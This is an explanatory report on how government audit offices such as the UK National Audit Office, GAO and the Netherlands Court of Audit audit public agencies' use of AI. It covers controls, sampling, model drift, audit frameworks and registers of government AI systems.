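# How government audit offices use AI and audit public decisions made with it

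## What does an audit office do, and what changes when an agency uses AI?

An audit office is a state's independent external auditor. Official texts call it a supreme audit institution. It examines how ministries and agencies raise and spend public money, checks whether they have followed the law, and reports the results, in most countries to parliament. The United Kingdom has the National Audit Office, the United States has the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and Indonesia has an audit board, the BPK. Nearly all the audit offices of United Nations member states belong to INTOSAI, the international organisation that issues their shared standards and guidance. The offices are small compared with the governments they audit. The National Audit Office has around 1,100 staff and certified 413 sets of accounts in one year, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026).

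Who an audit office answers to varies by country. IDI, the INTOSAI body that supports audit offices in developing countries, distinguishes three models. In the United Kingdom and most of the Commonwealth, a single auditor general heads the office and sends reports to a parliamentary committee. In Indonesia, Japan and Germany, a board heads the office and submits the reports. In France, Turkey and Brazil, the office belongs to the judicial system and can pass judgment on how officials used public funds.

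### Internal auditors, regulators and courts

An audit office is easily confused with other bodies that check on government, such as internal auditors, who work inside a department and answer to its head. An audit office is outside the department, and *The Lima Declaration* (2019), a founding text that INTOSAI's members adopted in 1977, gives it the task of judging whether the internal auditors are effective.

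A regulator enforces rules on the organisations it supervises and can usually fine them or order them to stop an activity. Most audit offices have neither power. They publish findings, the audited body must respond, and parliament can summon the officials concerned. According to the declaration, the government remains "fully and solely responsible for its acts and omissions" and cannot use its auditor's findings to excuse them.

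A court settles disputes that people bring to it, and its rulings bind the parties, whereas an audit office chooses what to examine and typically looks at thousands of decisions together. If an agency wrongly refuses a tenant's claim for housing benefit, the tenant needs to go to a tribunal. The audit office may report that the agency makes the same mistake in one claim out of twenty, but it will not award the tenant anything. France is a partial exception. According to OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a litigation chamber within the French Court of Accounts has, since a 2023 reform, heard cases of serious financial misconduct by public managers.

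### Financial, compliance and performance audit

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) defines the three main kinds of work that public auditors do. One British ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), provides an example of each.

A financial audit checks whether an organisation's accounts are free from material misstatement, meaning any error or fraud large enough to affect a reader's decisions. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2025-26* records that Gareth Davies, who heads the British office as Comptroller and Auditor General, concluded that the department's accounts for that year gave a true and fair view.

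A compliance audit checks whether activities and payments followed the laws and rules that govern them. A department can record its payments accurately and still fail this audit, as the DWP did. Davies qualified his opinion on the regularity of its benefit spending, the 38th year in a row that the department's accounts had received such a qualification. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that a payment to somebody with no entitlement, or at a rate other than the one in legislation, does not conform with Parliament's intentions. The DWP estimates that it overpaid 6.0% of its benefit spending outside the State Pension, or £9.7 billion; for Housing Benefit the rate was 6.2%. The threshold for qualifying the opinion has so far been 1%. Davies now thinks a rate below 1% is unfeasible under the present benefits system and is considering a higher threshold.

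A performance audit examines whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) has studied how well the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) fights fraud and error. Civil Service World's *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP's fraud strategy, NAO warns* reported that counter-fraud work, including machine learning, had saved an estimated £4.5 billion since 2022.

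An agency's use of AI can come up in any of the three types of audit. A model may help produce a figure in the accounts, contribute to an unlawful refusal, or cost more than it saves.

### Evidence, controls and samples

Findings in every type of audit rest on evidence. INTOSAI counts as evidence any information the auditor uses to determine whether the subject of the audit meets the criteria, such as records, emails, the auditor's own observations and testimony from officials. The evidence has to be relevant, valid and reliable, and there has to be enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person. Auditors gather it by inspecting documents, asking questions, watching the work, redoing calculations or repeating procedures themselves. An auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence must say so. If the gap is both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion.

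In a fictional example, an agency decides 100,000 housing benefit claims a year. Its software applies the entitlement rules to every claim. A model then scores each claim for the risk of error or fraud and flags 2,000 for a caseworker to check. The caseworkers find that 600 of the 2,000 are wrong. For the other 98,000, the software's result takes effect without any official looking at the claim.

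An auditor of this agency would usually start by examining its controls, the steps that prevent or catch errors, rather than by reworking claims. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the American office's manual for auditing controls that depend on computer systems, sorts these controls into three types. User controls are things people do with the system, such as a caseworker comparing a flagged claim with the tenant's lease. Application controls are part of the software itself, such as a check that rejects a claim with no income figure. General controls apply across all or most of an organisation's systems, and auditors commonly call them IT general controls.

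IT general controls keep a system working as approved. They limit who can access the system and what each person can do in it. They divide duties, so that the programmer who writes a change cannot also approve it. They require staff to authorise, document, test and independently review each change before it goes live, and they provide for recovery after a breakdown. When these controls are weak, everything that depends on them is less reliable. For example, if anyone in the agency can alter the entitlement software unnoticed, correct calculations in March are no evidence that it calculated correctly in June. Auditors therefore check whether each control is well designed, exists in practice and operated consistently throughout the period.

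Then they test individual claims, but almost never all of them. INTOSAI accepted in 1977 that an audit can rarely cover everything and that offices would have to sample. Sampling works because a modest random sample is enough to estimate the error rate in a large population fairly well. If an auditor draws 400 of the 100,000 claims at random and finds 24 wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 6%, plus or minus roughly 2.3 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. The DWP also estimates fraud and error by sampling, and in 2025-26 its sampling covered benefits that made up 91% of its benefit expenditure.

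The condition is that every item can be drawn. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard on sampling, includes this in its definition of sampling: all units must "have a chance of selection". The agency's 2,000 flagged claims do not meet this condition, because the model picked them for looking suspicious. Of those claims, 600 were wrong, so the model's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 30%. The flagged claims alone don't reveal its recall, the share of all wrong claims that it caught. If 2,000 of the year's claims were wrong, the model caught 30% of them. If 6,000 were wrong, it caught 10%, and 5,400 wrong claims went through unchecked. The agency can't tell which figure is closer without examining some of the other 98,000 claims.

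### Where AI enters a decision

Officials use the word AI for kinds of systems that auditors have to treat quite differently from one another. The oldest kind follows fixed rules that people wrote, such as refusing a claim if savings exceed the limit. Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*, class this rule-based software as symbolic AI and distinguish it from machine learning, in which the system derives patterns from historical data without step-by-step human instructions. Many agencies would not call their rule-based software AI, but the label matters less to an auditor than whether there is a written rule to read.

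Two kinds of machine learning matter most here. Predictive models estimate an outcome or sort cases into classes, often giving the result as a risk score. Generative models produce new content, such as a letter or a summary of a file. An agent is a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using other software along the way. Agents now usually have a generative model at their core.

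| Step | What happens at the housing benefit agency | Where a system could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A tenant sends a form, payslips and a lease | A generative model extracts the rent and income from the documents |
| Scoring | The agency ranks claims by risk of error or fraud | A predictive model gives each claim a score and flags 2,000 |
| Recommendation | A caseworker receives a proposed outcome | Fixed rules calculate the amount; a generative model drafts a summary of the file |
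| Official's decision | The caseworker approves, changes or refuses the claim | Software records the decision and the reasons |
| Appeal | The tenant challenges the outcome before a tribunal | A generative model assembles the papers for the hearing |

An AI agent can take several steps on a case, so its work does not fit into one row of data. Before a caseworker opens the file, the agent might detect a missing payslip, write to the tenant for it, look up the rent in another database and prepare a recommendation. The auditor then has to account for each of the agent's choices, rather than a single score.

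The official's role matters as much as the type of system. In an AI-assisted decision, a model's output informs what an official decides. An automated decision takes effect without an official considering the individual case. The fictional agency makes both kinds. A caseworker looks at each of its 2,000 flagged claims, so those decisions are AI-assisted. The remaining 98,000 are automated, but the model influenced them too, because nobody looked at claims with low scores. An agency can thus truthfully say that a human decides every case the model flags, even when most of its decisions involve no human. In practice the boundary is less clear, since a caseworker who approves whatever appears on the screen has considered the case only formally.

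### What AI changes for the auditor

*The NAO's AI Strategy* (National Audit Office, 2026) describes AI systems as typically "data-driven, probabilistic and capable of evolving over time". Each of these properties disrupts a usual auditing practice.

When an agency uses fixed rules, an auditor can read each rule, compare it with the legislation and redo the calculation. A predictive model relies on numerical weights learned from past cases, and none of these weights corresponds to a clause in the housing benefit regulations. The auditor therefore has to examine the data the model learned from and how well the model performs. That data can be misleading because it depends on whom investigators chose to check. If they concentrated on self-employed tenants, the records will contain many errors by self-employed tenants, even if this group makes no more errors than others.

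The output is also a probability. If the agency has calibrated its model well, about three in ten claims with a score of 0.3 will be wrong and the other seven will be fine. An auditor therefore can't judge the model from a single case, such as an innocent tenant who was flagged or a fraudster who was caught, and needs the rates over many cases. Someone also has to choose the score at which a claim is flagged. The agency may flag 2,000 claims simply because it has enough caseworkers for 2,000 checks, which is a decision about policy and money even if it looks like a technical setting.

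A pilot result is weak evidence about later years, because a system can perform differently in live use. The DWP justified launching a system for Housing Benefit with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount. Over three years of live use, the figure was one in three, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Big Brother Watch is a campaign group, but its figures came from the DWP, and The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported the same result from official data. One in three may still be far better than picking claims at random, depending on how common errors are among all claims.

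An agency may also change its model deliberately by retraining it on newer cases, or a supplier may replace the version it hosts. The ordinary controls over software changes still apply, but they were designed for changes that a reviewer can read line by line. Retraining can change every claim's score without changing the program's code. An auditor who arrives after the end of the year may be examining decisions made by three versions of a model when the agency has kept only one.

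Often the agency does not hold the model. A supplier may keep the weights, training data and test results, and treat them as trade secrets. INTOSAI's members have held since 1977 that an audit office should have access to all records relating to financial management, but access was poor in practice even before AI became common. OECD/IDI report that fewer than half of 166 audit offices surveyed in 2023 reported full access to the information they needed, down from 70% in 2017. Offices that already struggle to get documents from ministries are poorly placed to obtain a supplier's model.

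The agency is still responsible for its decisions when it uses AI. The DWP defines a wrong payment that results from the department's mistaken assessment as official error, and a mistaken assessment by its model should presumably count the same way. Who caused an error can be disputed even when no AI is involved. Since 2018-19, Davies has objected that the DWP blames claimants for some overpayments even though its own records showed what other benefits they were receiving.

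Finally, a single error can affect many more claims. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets only their own claims wrong. If a document-reading model misreads one common type of payslip, and 3% of tenants send that type, the agency gets 3,000 claims wrong in a year. This is the least new of the changes, because fixed-rule software has always repeated its mistakes, and the 1977 declaration already had a section on auditing electronic data processing. The repetition also helps the auditor, because it leaves a pattern. Once someone finds the pattern, the agency can correct every affected claim, which is rarely possible when a few hundred caseworkers make different mistakes.

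### Auditor and user

Audit offices can use AI too. Auditors can use a model to search thousands of contracts or to pick out payments worth testing, and the doubts about the housing benefit model then apply to theirs. The UK's National Audit Office calls this its "dual role", as auditor of public services that use AI and as a user of AI itself. An office that cannot explain how its own model selected a payment will have trouble criticising an agency for the same failing. Under INTOSAI's principles, an audit office is also solely responsible for its reports, even where it has relied on the work of others. The National Audit Office acknowledges that it is at an early stage in both roles. It expects to have a small number of case studies in auditing AI by 2027, and expects both auditing AI and its own staff's use of AI to be routine between 2030 and 2035.

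## What do INTOSAI and national frameworks tell auditors to check?

An auditor can find fault with the housing benefit agency's model only by measuring it against a standard, starting with legislation and the agency's own rules. For anything these don't cover, auditors rely on guidance from INTOSAI and individual audit offices, hardly any of which binds the agency.

### INTOSAI's standards and IT guidance

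INTOSAI issues three kinds of pronouncement, according to its *Invitation to comment*. Principles define the role of audit offices in society and what they need to function. Standards, or ISSAIs, set requirements for audits. Guidance documents, or GUIDs, explain how to apply the standards. INTOSAI cannot force a national office to use any of them. An office that declares in its reports that it follows the ISSAIs must meet their requirements, but the GUIDs are still only advice.

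The ISSAIs require suitable criteria and sufficient evidence for an audit of a model, as for any other audit, but contain no tests for a model. INTOSAI's closest guidance is about computer systems in general. GUID 5100 covers audits of information systems, and GUID 5101 covers audits of information security. *Key Adoptions, Endorsements, and Appointments Made at INCOSAI XXV*, by the journal editor Jessica Du, lists GUID 5101 among the documents that INTOSAI's congress endorsed in October 2025. INTOSAI's working group on IT audit also has a more practical IT Audit Handbook. Between 2023 and 2025 the group developed detailed audit matrices to support it, according to Daily Excelsior's *INTOSAI adopts cybersecurity, remote audits work plan for 2026-28*.

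This material is useful for auditing AI because a model runs on ordinary servers and databases. It helps an auditor find out who could have altered the housing benefit model and whether anyone approved the change. It is much less useful for checking whether the model flags the right claims.

INTOSAI does not appear to have a pronouncement specific to AI, or to be drafting one. Du's list of endorsements includes none on AI. INTOSAI's *Implementation of the Strategic Development Plan (SDP 2023–2028)* describes five projects on access to the pronouncements, terminology, the principles, the clarity of the standards and a better approach to guidance. The guidance project could eventually lead to a GUID on AI, but AI is not its stated subject. The IT audit working group prioritizes cybersecurity and remote audits that use internet-connected devices in its 2026-28 plan.

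The plans could still change. A draft of INTOSAI's strategic plan (2023) provided for a review in 2025 and, if necessary, a new plan for 2026-2028. But under the procedure in INTOSAI's *PSC concept papers* (2024), the congress endorses the final text of any new pronouncement, and it next meets in 2028.

### The 2025 congress and IDI's programme

One of the two technical themes at INTOSAI's 2025 congress in Sharm El-Sheikh was "The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing", so it was mostly about auditors' own tools. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports that Egypt's audit office surveyed more than 60 others before the congress, and 90% of them were planning to use AI in their audits.

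Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at Norway's audit office, told delegates that AI is an IT system and that auditors already know how to audit IT systems. He suggested asking why the agency introduced AI, whether its assumptions were reasonable, whether the system is transparent and explainable, and whether anyone has dealt with bias. These are sensible questions for a first interview, but an agency could answer all four well even if its model has deteriorated since launch.

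INTOSAI's congress adopted the *Sharm El-Sheikh Declaration* (2025), a collective commitment by INTOSAI's members. Du's *INTOSAI Approves the Sharm Declaration at INCOSAI XXV* reports that the commitment includes oversight of governments' use of AI. Such a commitment may help an audit office argue for staff and access, but it gives auditors no requirements to test.

IDI's current programme covers both auditors' use of AI and audits of governments' AI. According to IDI's *Audit Tech & AI*, it grew out of a technology initiative that ran from 2022 to 2025. IDI's *Relevant SAIs Operational Plan 2026* (2025) includes professional education on technology and AI for auditors, and training in strategic decisions for the heads of audit offices. However, the programme's most visible project focuses mainly on auditors' own tools. IDI's *AI & Tech in Audit* describes a competition in which 75 participants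 in 15 teams will build prototypes between October 2026 and February 2027. None of its ten tracks is about auditing a government's AI. For tests of a government's AI, auditors have to turn to frameworks that national offices wrote.

### The white paper and its audit catalogue

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint white paper on auditing machine learning in November 2020 (AI Standards Hub, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, 2020). They drew on research, their audits of conventional software and pilot audits of machine learning, according to the German office's summary (Bundesrechnungshof, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*). The paper comes with an audit catalogue with suggested tests, and a helper tool that produces a questionnaire for a particular audit.

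The offices updated the white paper in 2023, and Brazil's audit office has since joined them. According to the National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, the catalogue now covers governance, data, model development, evaluation before launch, change control and live operation. It is advice from six offices and has no formal INTOSAI status, but it is probably the closest thing to a shared international method.

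The National Audit Office has summarised the risks that the five offices identified. Developers often concentrate on improving one numerical measure and neglect legality, transparency and fairness. The officials who will use the model may never tell the developers what they need. Agencies that lack their own specialists may buy a model without knowing how to maintain it. As an example of the first risk, a contractor at the housing benefit agency might raise the model's precision by having it flag only the most obvious errors. Caseworkers would then be checking claims that a simple rule could have caught.

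Several of the tests need little mathematics. Beckstrom's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* recommends finding out whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model after the consultants leave. Auditors also ask for proof that the developers kept the test cases separate from the cases the model learned from. Accuracy measured on the latter will probably be too high, because the model may have fitted peculiarities of those cases that do not recur. Auditors with more technical skill can review the code and its documentation to see whether someone else could reproduce the model, and can compare the model with simpler alternatives.

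A Norwegian audit from 2023-24 shows how this works as a list of requests. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, from Norway's audit office, merges questions from the white paper with questions from the Dutch framework below. To answer them, an agency would need to produce:

- a statement of the system's purpose, a risk analysis and a list of who is responsible for what
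- the sources of its data, the legal basis for using them and, where applicable, a data protection impact assessment
- an account of how developers chose the training and test data, and their reasons for the design
- performance figures, including any comparison with other models
- records of access rights, changes, logs and back-ups
- for a purchased system, the supplier's performance figures and its agreements on logging, changes and support

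Riksrevisjonen's auditors rate each requirement low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and calculate a percentage for each ethical principle. For example, a system rated high on one requirement, medium on two and low on one scores 2 out of 4, or 50%, for that principle. The percentages make systems easy to compare, but each requirement counts equally. A system with well-documented settings and no monitoring could score the same as one with good monitoring and undocumented settings, although the second seems much less dangerous. Riksrevisjonen treats the result as a level of activity and accepts that a low or medium rating may be good enough for some systems.

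### The Dutch framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced a framework with five perspectives. Governance and accountability covers who owns the algorithm, who maintains it and what the agency has agreed with its suppliers. Model and data covers data quality, possible bias, and how the agency develops, tests and maintains the model. The privacy perspective is based mainly on the European Union's data protection regulation. IT general controls include access, passwords and logs for the algorithm and for the database and operating system it runs on.

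Questions about the fifth perspective, ethics, are spread across the other four. Its four themes are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability. The court drew on the European Commission's ethics guidelines and linked them to concrete risks, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*. For prevention of harm, for example, an auditor can check whether an unauthorised person could alter the data.

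Unlike the white paper, the Dutch framework also covers algorithms that don't learn from data, so it is useful for many of the algorithms governments run, including the fixed entitlement rules at the housing benefit agency. The court tested it on three algorithms in 2021 and used it to audit nine in 2022. Version 2.0 replaced the 2021 edition in 2024.

### GAO's framework

GAO published its AI Accountability Framework in June 2021 and was still using it in 2024, in an audit of the Department of Homeland Security. The framework contains 31 practices under four principles, with questions and audit procedures for each. It gives GAO's auditors criteria that federal agencies can read in advance, though it does not bind those agencies.

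Under governance, auditors look at goals, responsibilities, staff skills, risk management and technical specifications. Under data, they examine the data used to build the system and, separately, the data it processes in operation. Under performance, they assess both the individual components and the whole system, because components that work well separately can still fail when combined. For example, a document-reading model might extract every tenant's rent correctly but record it as a weekly amount, when the scoring model is built to use a monthly one. Under monitoring, they check how the system behaves after launch, the records of any corrections, and whether the system is still useful or ready for wider use.

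### The British guide and an academic proposal

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (May 2026) sets out questions for audit and risk assurance committees to put to managers. These committees oversee a public body's controls from within. The guide covers nine areas: innovation, strategy, leadership and skills, data, security, pilots, scaling, guardrails, and workforce and culture. For instance, committees could ask how the organisation will decide whether to stop, scale or redesign a pilot. One danger the guide identifies is a pilot that drifts into live use without proper controls.

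The guide is the most up to date of these documents on the products departments now use, such as office assistants and AI features embedded in other software. It is also the least technical, and an external auditor could not reach a finding with it alone. It helps the auditor indirectly, because a committee that has asked these questions and kept the answers will have minutes and papers to examine.

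*Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) proposes a framework for audit offices in any country. Auditors first determine the audit's purpose and scope and the system's level of risk, then choose methods to match. Reviewing the documents may be enough for a minimal-risk system. If the system is high-risk or complex, auditors also assess the model itself, and they need access to it to run technical tests. A questionnaire covers data, privacy, bias, robustness, transparency and human oversight, with scores from 1 (critical) to 5 (excellent).

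Brand and colleagues think the Dutch framework pays too little attention to human rights and should separate bias from robustness instead of grouping both under model and data. Their own framework has been used less in practice. They tried it on a Dutch visa system without contacting the ministry, and the published information was not enough to assess the system's risk management. The framework is still a proposal, though a thorough one, by a lawyer and two specialists at a machine learning company.

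### When a model's accuracy falls

A model can become less accurate even if no one changes it. The housing benefit model may have been trained on data from years when most tenants had one employer and a regular payslip. If many now work through apps and their income changes every week, the old patterns no longer predict errors well. Specialists call this change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes concept drift. A review of IT general controls might not reveal it, because the program and its weights are still as the agency approved them.

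Each framework leads an auditor to ask for something different.

| Framework | What the auditor would request | How the problem could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| White paper catalogue, as merged into the list by Riksrevisjonen | Plans and staff time for monitoring and retraining; evidence that someone monitors the output; current test data | The agency has a plan and staff but no minimum level of accuracy |
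| Dutch framework | Arrangements for maintenance, and regular reviews of whether the algorithm still does its job | Reviews concentrate on legal compliance |
| GAO's framework | A monitoring plan, the range of drift the agency will accept, and records of results and corrections | The agency has chosen a very wide range |
| National Audit Office guide | Managers' assurance that systems "remain safe and effective over time" | Managers give a general assurance without figures |
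| Brand and colleagues | Precision, recall and similar measures over time; checks for drift; retraining on recent cases | The agency calculates precision from flagged cases and never estimates recall |

GAO's request is the most useful of these because it makes the agency say in advance what would count as failure. Brand and colleagues' is the most specific about measurement. An auditor could sensibly combine both with the Norwegian questions about who has the time and authority to act on a bad result.

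Precision can fall because the model has got worse or because fewer claims are wrong. Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 flagged claims were wrong last year and only 400 are wrong this year, so precision has fallen from 30% to 20%. If 6,000 of the 100,000 claims were wrong in both years, the model has got worse, because it used to find errors at five times the rate of a random check and now finds them at just over three times that rate. But if the total number of wrong claims fell from 6,000 to 4,000, a random check would find errors in 4% of claims instead of 6%. The model would then still find errors at five times the rate of a random check, and it would still catch 10% of all wrong claims. Auditors can't tell which of these has happened from the information requested in the table unless the agency also examines claims that the model did not flag.

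### What the frameworks leave open

The frameworks agree on most of the basics. An agency should be able to state its system's purpose, name the people responsible, explain where the data came from and show how well the system works, and it should keep monitoring the system after launch. These duties still apply when the agency buys the system from a supplier. An auditor who finds no monitoring can criticise the agency with some confidence, whichever framework the audit office uses. Some of these expectations are becoming law. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires detailed technical documentation for high-risk systems, and auditors can cite it where it applies.

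None of these frameworks sets a minimum accuracy for a system or a limit on how far its accuracy may fall. This is reasonable because the harm from an error may range from a wasted hour for a caseworker, when a benefit claim is wrongly flagged, to a death, when a scan misses a tumour. But if an agency sets no threshold of its own, auditors have none to hold it to. The best substitute is often the figure the agency used to justify the system. The DWP's Housing Benefit system, for example, performed well below its pilot in live use, so an auditor could ask what rate the business case needed to break even and who decided to continue.

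The frameworks also do not set sample sizes for checking a model's decisions. The general standards on audit sampling still apply, but under them the auditor decides which cases to draw from and how precise the estimate should be.

Generative models are a larger gap. The white paper and GAO's framework both date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although the white paper has since been revised. Brand and colleagues go furthest in addressing these models, adopting a three-layer method that Mökander and colleagues proposed in 2023. Auditors examine how the company that develops a language model governs its work, then test the model itself, and then audit the application that an agency has built with it. An audit office can realistically audit the application. The other two layers require cooperation from the developer, which may be a foreign company outside the office's legal powers.

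The suggested measures are also poorly suited to official work. Brand and colleagues mention BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by how much its wording overlaps with a reference text. A summary of a tenant's file could score well and still omit the rent increase the claim depends on. They also describe a test in which auditors ask a model many versions of the same question and compare the answers. This detects inconsistency, but a model that gets the regulations wrong in the same way every time would pass.

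There is even less guidance on agents. The National Audit Office's guide lists eight types of AI in government, including virtual assistants and coding assistants, but not agents. Brand and colleagues use the word in its broad textbook sense, which covers even a thermostat, and recommend that audit offices build agents to help their own staff. They don't say how to audit an agent that writes to tenants, searches databases and prepares recommendations.

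For now, an auditor can adapt the older questions about access. Riksrevisjonen's list covers which applications and people can use a system, and with what privileges. For an agent, the auditor would ask which databases it can open, which letters it can send without approval, and whether the logs separate its actions from the caseworker's. The auditor would then know what the agent was able to do. It is harder to check whether the agent took the right steps in a particular claim, and none of these frameworks includes a test for that.

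## Can auditors find out where government uses AI?

In most countries, auditors can only partly find out where government uses AI. An auditor testing an agency's AI usually starts with a list of systems from the agency or a central register, but the lists audit offices have examined so far were often incomplete.

### Why an auditor needs a complete list

Audit offices have time to test only a few systems in depth, so they look for the ones that could do the most harm. But they can choose only from the systems they know about. Suppose the housing benefit agency lists 12 systems, including an office assistant and a tool that transcribes phone calls, but leaves out the model that flags claims. Even an auditor who tested all 12 thoroughly would miss the model that matters most to tenants.

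The AI systems missing from an agency's list are probably not a random sample. A team that never told head office about its model may also never have asked anyone to review it. If so, audit results from only the listed systems would make the agency look better than it is.

### Undeclared systems

An executive order from 2020 and a law from 2022 require most US federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026) reported that one of these agencies, the Small Business Administration (SBA), published no inventory for 2021 to 2023 because its officials believed they had nothing to report. However, the SBA had adopted a machine learning model in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Officials told GAO that they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

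In 2024 the SBA introduced an agency-wide reporting form and compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses. It said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it did not. When GAO asked why, the responsible staff had left and there was no record of the key decisions. The SBA paused all its AI uses in March 2025. Its first public inventory, in March 2026, listed seven early-stage projects, so the fraud model never appeared in a public inventory while the agency was using it. The SBA accepted GAO's recommendation to write down its procedures and assign responsibility for them. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require it to carry out the recommendation.

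According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026), Senator Joni Ernst had already written to the SBA in 2024 to ask why it had not reported AI that it had publicly acknowledged using against fraud. Auditors can, with little effort, check an agency's press releases and speeches for AI uses it has not reported.

### AI that comes with other software

An agency can also acquire AI without looking for it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 acquisitions at four federal agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. One agency, the General Services Administration, had bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment. The supplier included a customer service chatbot that the agency had not stated a need for.

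GAO recognises that agencies can get new features faster this way. But if the contract has no terms on AI, the agency is more exposed to unexpected costs and to a model that becomes less reliable. Using an existing contract can cause similar problems. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency did this to get a planning tool in time, and then could not require the supplier to test it after the award.

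GAO did not choose the 13 cases to be representative, so they don't show how often suppliers add AI without being asked. A chatbot in maintenance software is unlikely to do much harm. However, a supplier could also add a feature that summarises tenants' files without being asked, and an auditor who read only the original contract would not find it.

### The Dutch survey

The Netherlands Court of Audit has tried to count AI systems across the country's whole central government. It asked 70 organisations, chosen for their effect on citizens and businesses, to list the AI systems they were using, were trying out, or had tried and stopped within the past five years. All 70 replied. The court's report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), counted 433 systems: 120 were in use, 167 were in trials, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

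Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, were in the government's public Algorithm Register. That percentage makes the register look worse than it was, because many systems did not have to be registered. A third had already ended, and the deadline for registering systems with a significant impact was the end of 2025. But at most 22 of the 120 systems in use, or 18%, were registered.

There may have been more than 433 systems. The court relied on what organisations reported and did not check whether their answers were complete. It also left out military and national security systems, and officials' use of tools such as ChatGPT on personal accounts. Of the 287 systems in use or in trials, organisations had bought 83 from outside suppliers. One organisation told the court that IT products increasingly contain AI, so there was a real chance of acquiring it unknowingly. A few organisations were not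 sure whether they were using a kind of AI that the EU was about to ban.

The definition of AI also affects what auditors find. The court used the definition in the EU's AI Act, but took it to mean only systems that learn from data. The organisations' answers therefore included antivirus software but not simple rule-based systems. On the court's reading, the housing benefit agency would declare its scoring model but not its entitlement software, which calculates every claim. An auditor interested in automated decisions needs a list of both kinds of system.

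### Agencies that rate their own risks

The Algemene Rekenkamer found no recorded risk assessment for 155 of the 287 systems in use or in trials. The organisations said that nobody had assessed the risks of 81 of these systems, and they did not know whether anyone had done so for the other 74. Some explained that a trial was still at too early a stage. That is a fair reason for a small experiment, but a third of the systems that the organisations themselves considered high-risk also had no such assessment.

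The organisations also estimated each system's risk category under the AI Act. They rated only 30 of the 287 as high-risk, and did not know the category of 42. High-risk systems have to meet strict requirements, whereas minimal-risk systems face no further requirements under the act. Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, warned in the court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* that this gives organisations an incentive to choose the lowest category.

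An agency may give a system a low risk rating honestly. Three organisations rated systems for comparing fingerprints as minimal, limited and high risk, and all three could be right, because the category depends on what the system is for. The Dutch finance ministry later placed none of the tax authority's algorithms in its high-risk category and 84 in the category for other algorithms with a significant impact. This may also be correct, but an audit office that tested only high-risk systems would test nothing at the tax authority. Auditors would do better to sort systems by whether they influence a payment, a penalty or an inspection, and to check the agency's own rating.

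### Public registers since 2024

The Dutch Algorithm Register grew from 675 entries at the start of 2025 to 1,000 by September, according to a letter from the junior interior minister to the lower house of parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026.

These totals can't be used to update the 5% figure, because the register also covers municipalities (Amsterdam alone had 69 entries) and includes simple algorithms that the survey excluded. A new percentage would require a new count of the systems in use.

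Such a count can find many more algorithms than an agency has published. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency had published four algorithms before it set up a task force to look for more. The task force identified 38, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, and the agency published nine of them. Many of the rest may not have needed publishing, but an auditor would still want to know about them before choosing what to test.

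Dutch agencies have no general legal duty to use the register, and the junior minister decided in 2025 not to propose one for now. He did ask the central government's internal audit service to test whether the entries were accurate and complete. If the service does this well, the Court of Audit could build on its work instead of repeating it.

The United Kingdom's register is narrower. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts with the public directly. This usually excludes assistants that only help officials search internal documents. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that the standard would be mandatory. As in the Netherlands, auditors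 can tell little about the register's coverage from the number of records unless someone also counts the tools that should have one.

### What twelve European audit offices found

Some governments have no overall count of their own AI uses. Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve audit offices, led by Israel's, compared how well prepared their governments were for AI. Their joint report is *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, INTOSAI's European regional organisation. The offices chose nine topics by vote and developed more than 92 yes/no, numerical and open questions. They grouped the open answers under common headings to compare countries.

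Five of the ten offices that answered the question about project visibility said their government had conducted a national survey of AI use across its sectors. The other five said it had not. Only 44% reported a mechanism for assessing the results of AI projects, yet seven out of nine reported gains in productivity, so some of those gains are probably based on impressions rather than measurement. Of the six offices that described the indicators their governments used, five mentioned productivity or workload, but only two mentioned accuracy, such as the rate of false positives.

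Four of seven offices identified poor transparency and explainability as a security risk because these weaknesses make it harder to reconstruct how a system produced its output. Traceability was among the principles that governments' data-sharing policies mentioned least often. EUROSAI recommends audit trails and clear responsibility for decisions, including when a supplier runs the system.

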